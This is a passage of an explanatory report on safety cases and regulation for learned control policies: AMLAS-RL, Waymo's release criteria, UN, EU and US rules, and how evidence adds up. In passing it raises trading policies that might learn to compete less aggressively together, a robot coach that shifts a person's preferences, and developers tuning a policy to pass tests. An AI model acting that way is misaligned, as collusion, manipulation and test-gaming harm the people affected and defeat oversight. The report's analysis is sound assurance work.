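The table also shows that "always" is too strong, because the proofs rest on assumptions that test drives can only show usually hold. The engineers can defend the weaker claim that the car always stops if its sensors and brakes perform within stated limits, and that the sensors and brakes do so on all but a stated fraction of journeys. For ice, the easiest solution may be to narrow the claim and keep the cars off the road in freezing weather.

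### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case alongside the learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of written argument based on a template. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. One of their requirements is that a car 50 metres from a crossing identifies the pedestrians there. For the network, this becomes a rule that the box it draws round each pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

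No such rule exists for a braking policy, because whether an action is right depends on what happens afterwards. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore adapted the method as AMLAS-RL. Its requirements for the policy largely repeat those for the whole system, and plans for training and testing replace fixed datasets.

| Stage | What the team produces |
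|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the learned component must meet |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test for |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data or simulator, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | The policy, a log of design choices that includes the reward, and internal test results |
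| 5. Verification | Results and a log from a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour |

A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy, so they cannot tune the policy to pass. A failure at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers trained a policy, ran 1,000 trials and passed it to the verification team, which ran 500 random trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle. The team also built a Markov chain from 5,000 further runs and analysed it with a model checker.

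| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy missed two targets when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3 and did not carry out stage 6. The example supports their argument for having a second team run its own targeted tests, since the developers' random trials had revealed no problems.

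The results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 57 to 63 per cent, and with 250 trials, a rate of 57.6 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 52 to 64 per cent. Neither result shows whether the policy meets the 60 per cent target. The second requirement limits the time in each mission, but the results are averages, and many missions could take more than 20 steps even though the average is 15.5. The model checker's agreement with the random trials adds little evidence, because its Markov chain came from the same policy in the same simulator.

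The paper's formulas also contain mistakes. As printed, the first requirement is that the vehicle hits the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions, because the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal are swapped. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so it would reward the vehicle for a collision. The trained policy mostly avoids the obstacle, so the mistakes are probably only in the write-up. An assessor who checked only that every stage had its document would miss both.

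AMLAS assumes that the system-level requirements it receives are correct, so a poor policy can meet every requirement in a well-organised safety case. Here the 60 per cent target is lenient. In about a third of the developers' trials, the vehicle neither reached the goal nor hit the obstacle, so it ran out of energy. Successful missions ended with an average of 161 of 250 units left, which suggests that the policy sometimes gets stuck rather than narrowly failing to reach the goal.

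### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's release decisions involve a much larger system. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how the company decides that a release carries no unreasonable risk, which is the usual definition of safety in the industry's standards. It reviews each candidate against twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
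|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference model of behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Collision rates by severity, from driving and simulation, compared with human rates |
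| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
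| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", each with a deadline for resolution |
| Field safety | Monitoring in use, with the power to suspend all or part of the service |

The expert responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board also decides how fast to roll out the software, how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities. These limits matter because a fault has far fewer chances to hurt anybody in 100,000 miles of driving than in 10 million.

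Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders know what Waymo checks but not what counts as a pass. They say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. The criteria apply to any technology and include nothing specific to reinforcement learning, such as a review of the reward.

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant software updates. Compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria, but the release behind the school-bus violations still reached the road in August 2025, three months after the paper appeared. The published criteria cannot show whether the review did not test for a stopped car near a school bus, or did test for it and let the fault through.

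### What the rules demand of vehicles

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the main international rule for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, in two parallel versions that both require a safety case. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries that apply the first version will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the second, which has no mutual recognition. The first version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The UN sent it to governments on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

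Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, have an audited safety management system, and report on performance after release. Matching a careful driver is a harder test than Waymo's comparison with average drivers. Without crash rates for careful drivers, a manufacturer has to rely partly on a model of how such a driver would react.

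The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The original text suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles at an average of 25 mph. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets this target, nearly three times Waymo's total so far.

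The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving as of May 2026, and NHTSA acts mainly after problems appear, through investigations and recalls. In July 2026 it sent developers a letter warning about driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances (Holland & Knight, 2026). NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and a proposed chapter would cover safety cases. American companies can follow UL 4600, a voluntary standard that asks for a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving. Phil Koopman, who criticised Waymo's response to the school-bus cases, led the drafting of UL 4600.

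The UN regulation treats all technologies alike, but related papers discuss learning. One of them names reinforcement learning, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the forum's documents. It states that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field, and that retraining produces a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A Dutch proposal of October 2026, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would audit how a company manages its AI instead of requiring a new approval for every model update. This disagreement matters for any policy that a company retrains often. Auditing the company would be cheaper, but it would not show that a particular round of retraining left the policy's behaviour unchanged.

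### What the rules demand of trading programs and care robots

European trading firms have the most explicit testing duties. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which also requires kill functions, a firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must take place away from live markets and show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also check each year that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

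The regulation covers every trading algorithm, including learned policies, but it does not mention learned policies or specify whether weekly retraining counts as a substantial update. A firm also tests its program without its rivals' programs, so the program could pass every test and still learn alongside them to compete less aggressively.

American rules focus on trading orders. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to review its limits every year and its chief executive to certify them, but it prescribes no test of the program that sends the orders, though FINRA's guidance recommends such tests. The clearest American rule on a learned policy is the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's waiting times, which applies only to that system.

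The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. It lists incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards that a designer must reduce, but gives no method for testing a learned policy. It excludes toys, so it does not cover a storytelling robot sold as a toy.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires an outside body to assess machinery in which a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. That phrase fits a policy that keeps learning more clearly than one that is frozen after training. A robot whose safety depends on a hand-written guard may fall outside the requirement.

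These rules deal mainly with physical harm. The closest rule on robots that change what a person wants is in the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation, or by exploiting their age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A robot coach that gradually made somebody prefer entertainment to exercise would probably not reach that threshold.

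| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main demand | Mentions machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected in January 2027 | Safety case and monitoring | Related papers do |
| EU 2017/589 (trading) | In force | Tests before use, yearly review | No |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (trading) | In force | Limits on orders | No |
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition (robots) | Voluntary | Risk assessment and protective design | No specific method |
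| EU 2023/1230 (machinery) | Applies from January 2027 | Risk assessment, with outside assessment for some learned safety functions | Yes |

### Adding up different kinds of evidence

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate a single number for the whole safety case of a system as complex as Waymo's, so the company's managers use judgement to weigh the twelve results. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked a release.

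To work out how confident to be in a whole safety case, an assessor has to know how the doubts about its claims are connected, as well as how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the assessor should be 77 per cent sure of all five. If the doubts all come from one source, such as the sensors, the figure could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two claims can fail together, it is 75 per cent.

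Extra evidence for a claim adds less when it relies on the same assumptions as the existing evidence. Suppose a proof and a set of tests each support the claim that the car stops, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, both mislead 1 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same description of the brakes, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both mislead more than 5 per cent of the time. Measuring real braking would then add more than a second proof based on the same description.

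Small doubts about the argument can also add more risk than the argument accounts for. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system meets the European target of one death per 10 million hours, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the case is right. If the other 1 per cent is the chance of an overlooked fault that would kill somebody every 10,000 hours, the expected rate is 1.1 deaths per million hours, which is eleven times the target and almost entirely due to the assessor's doubt.

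Researchers have proposed formal methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods and found that they can give implausible answers. The methods' supporters had mostly offered worked examples instead of controlled tests. Probabilities are still useful inside a safety case, for instance to give a crash rate in a simulator, as long as nobody mistakes them for confidence in the case itself.

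### Who checks the case

The people who build a system know it best but also have the strongest incentive to judge it safe. At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the twelve methods. The owners of those methods check that the safety case describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues describe all of these reviewers as internal, so they can catch an individual engineer's blind spot more easily than one the whole company shares.

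Under the UN regulation, a public authority reviews the case, which makes the review more independent but requires the authority to understand the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a summary of a proposal for a UN working group, states that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. Japan has raised a related concern that when networks turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, investigators may not be able to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. A British paper from September 2026 found requirements in the new regulation with no matching provision for assessing them.

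Besides reading the safety case, an outside assessor with a working copy of the frozen policy and its simulator could write new tests, as the second team did in the York example, and train an adversary against the policy. Neither the law on trading algorithms nor Rule 15c3-5 gives outsiders a routine right to do this.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

Critics of safety cases, such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warn that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Leveson argues that they should look for ways in which it is unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry under Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that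 the aircraft was safe, treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that caused the fire.

Defenders reply that this was a bad safety case, and that a good one forces engineers to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken. AMLAS tries to prevent the Nimrod's problem by running alongside development, so that engineers can still change the design if they find a gap in the argument. Waymo's safety case has a different purpose, which the company says is to document and "pressure-test" a safety framework it already uses to approve releases.

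Neither side has much direct evidence. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can fail, but not how often, or whether the same people would have done better without a safety case. The York example shows that targeted tests found a weakness, but a team could have run those tests without writing a safety argument. A fairer trial would give several teams the same policy with the same planted faults, ask half of them to write a safety case, and count the faults each half found in the same time.
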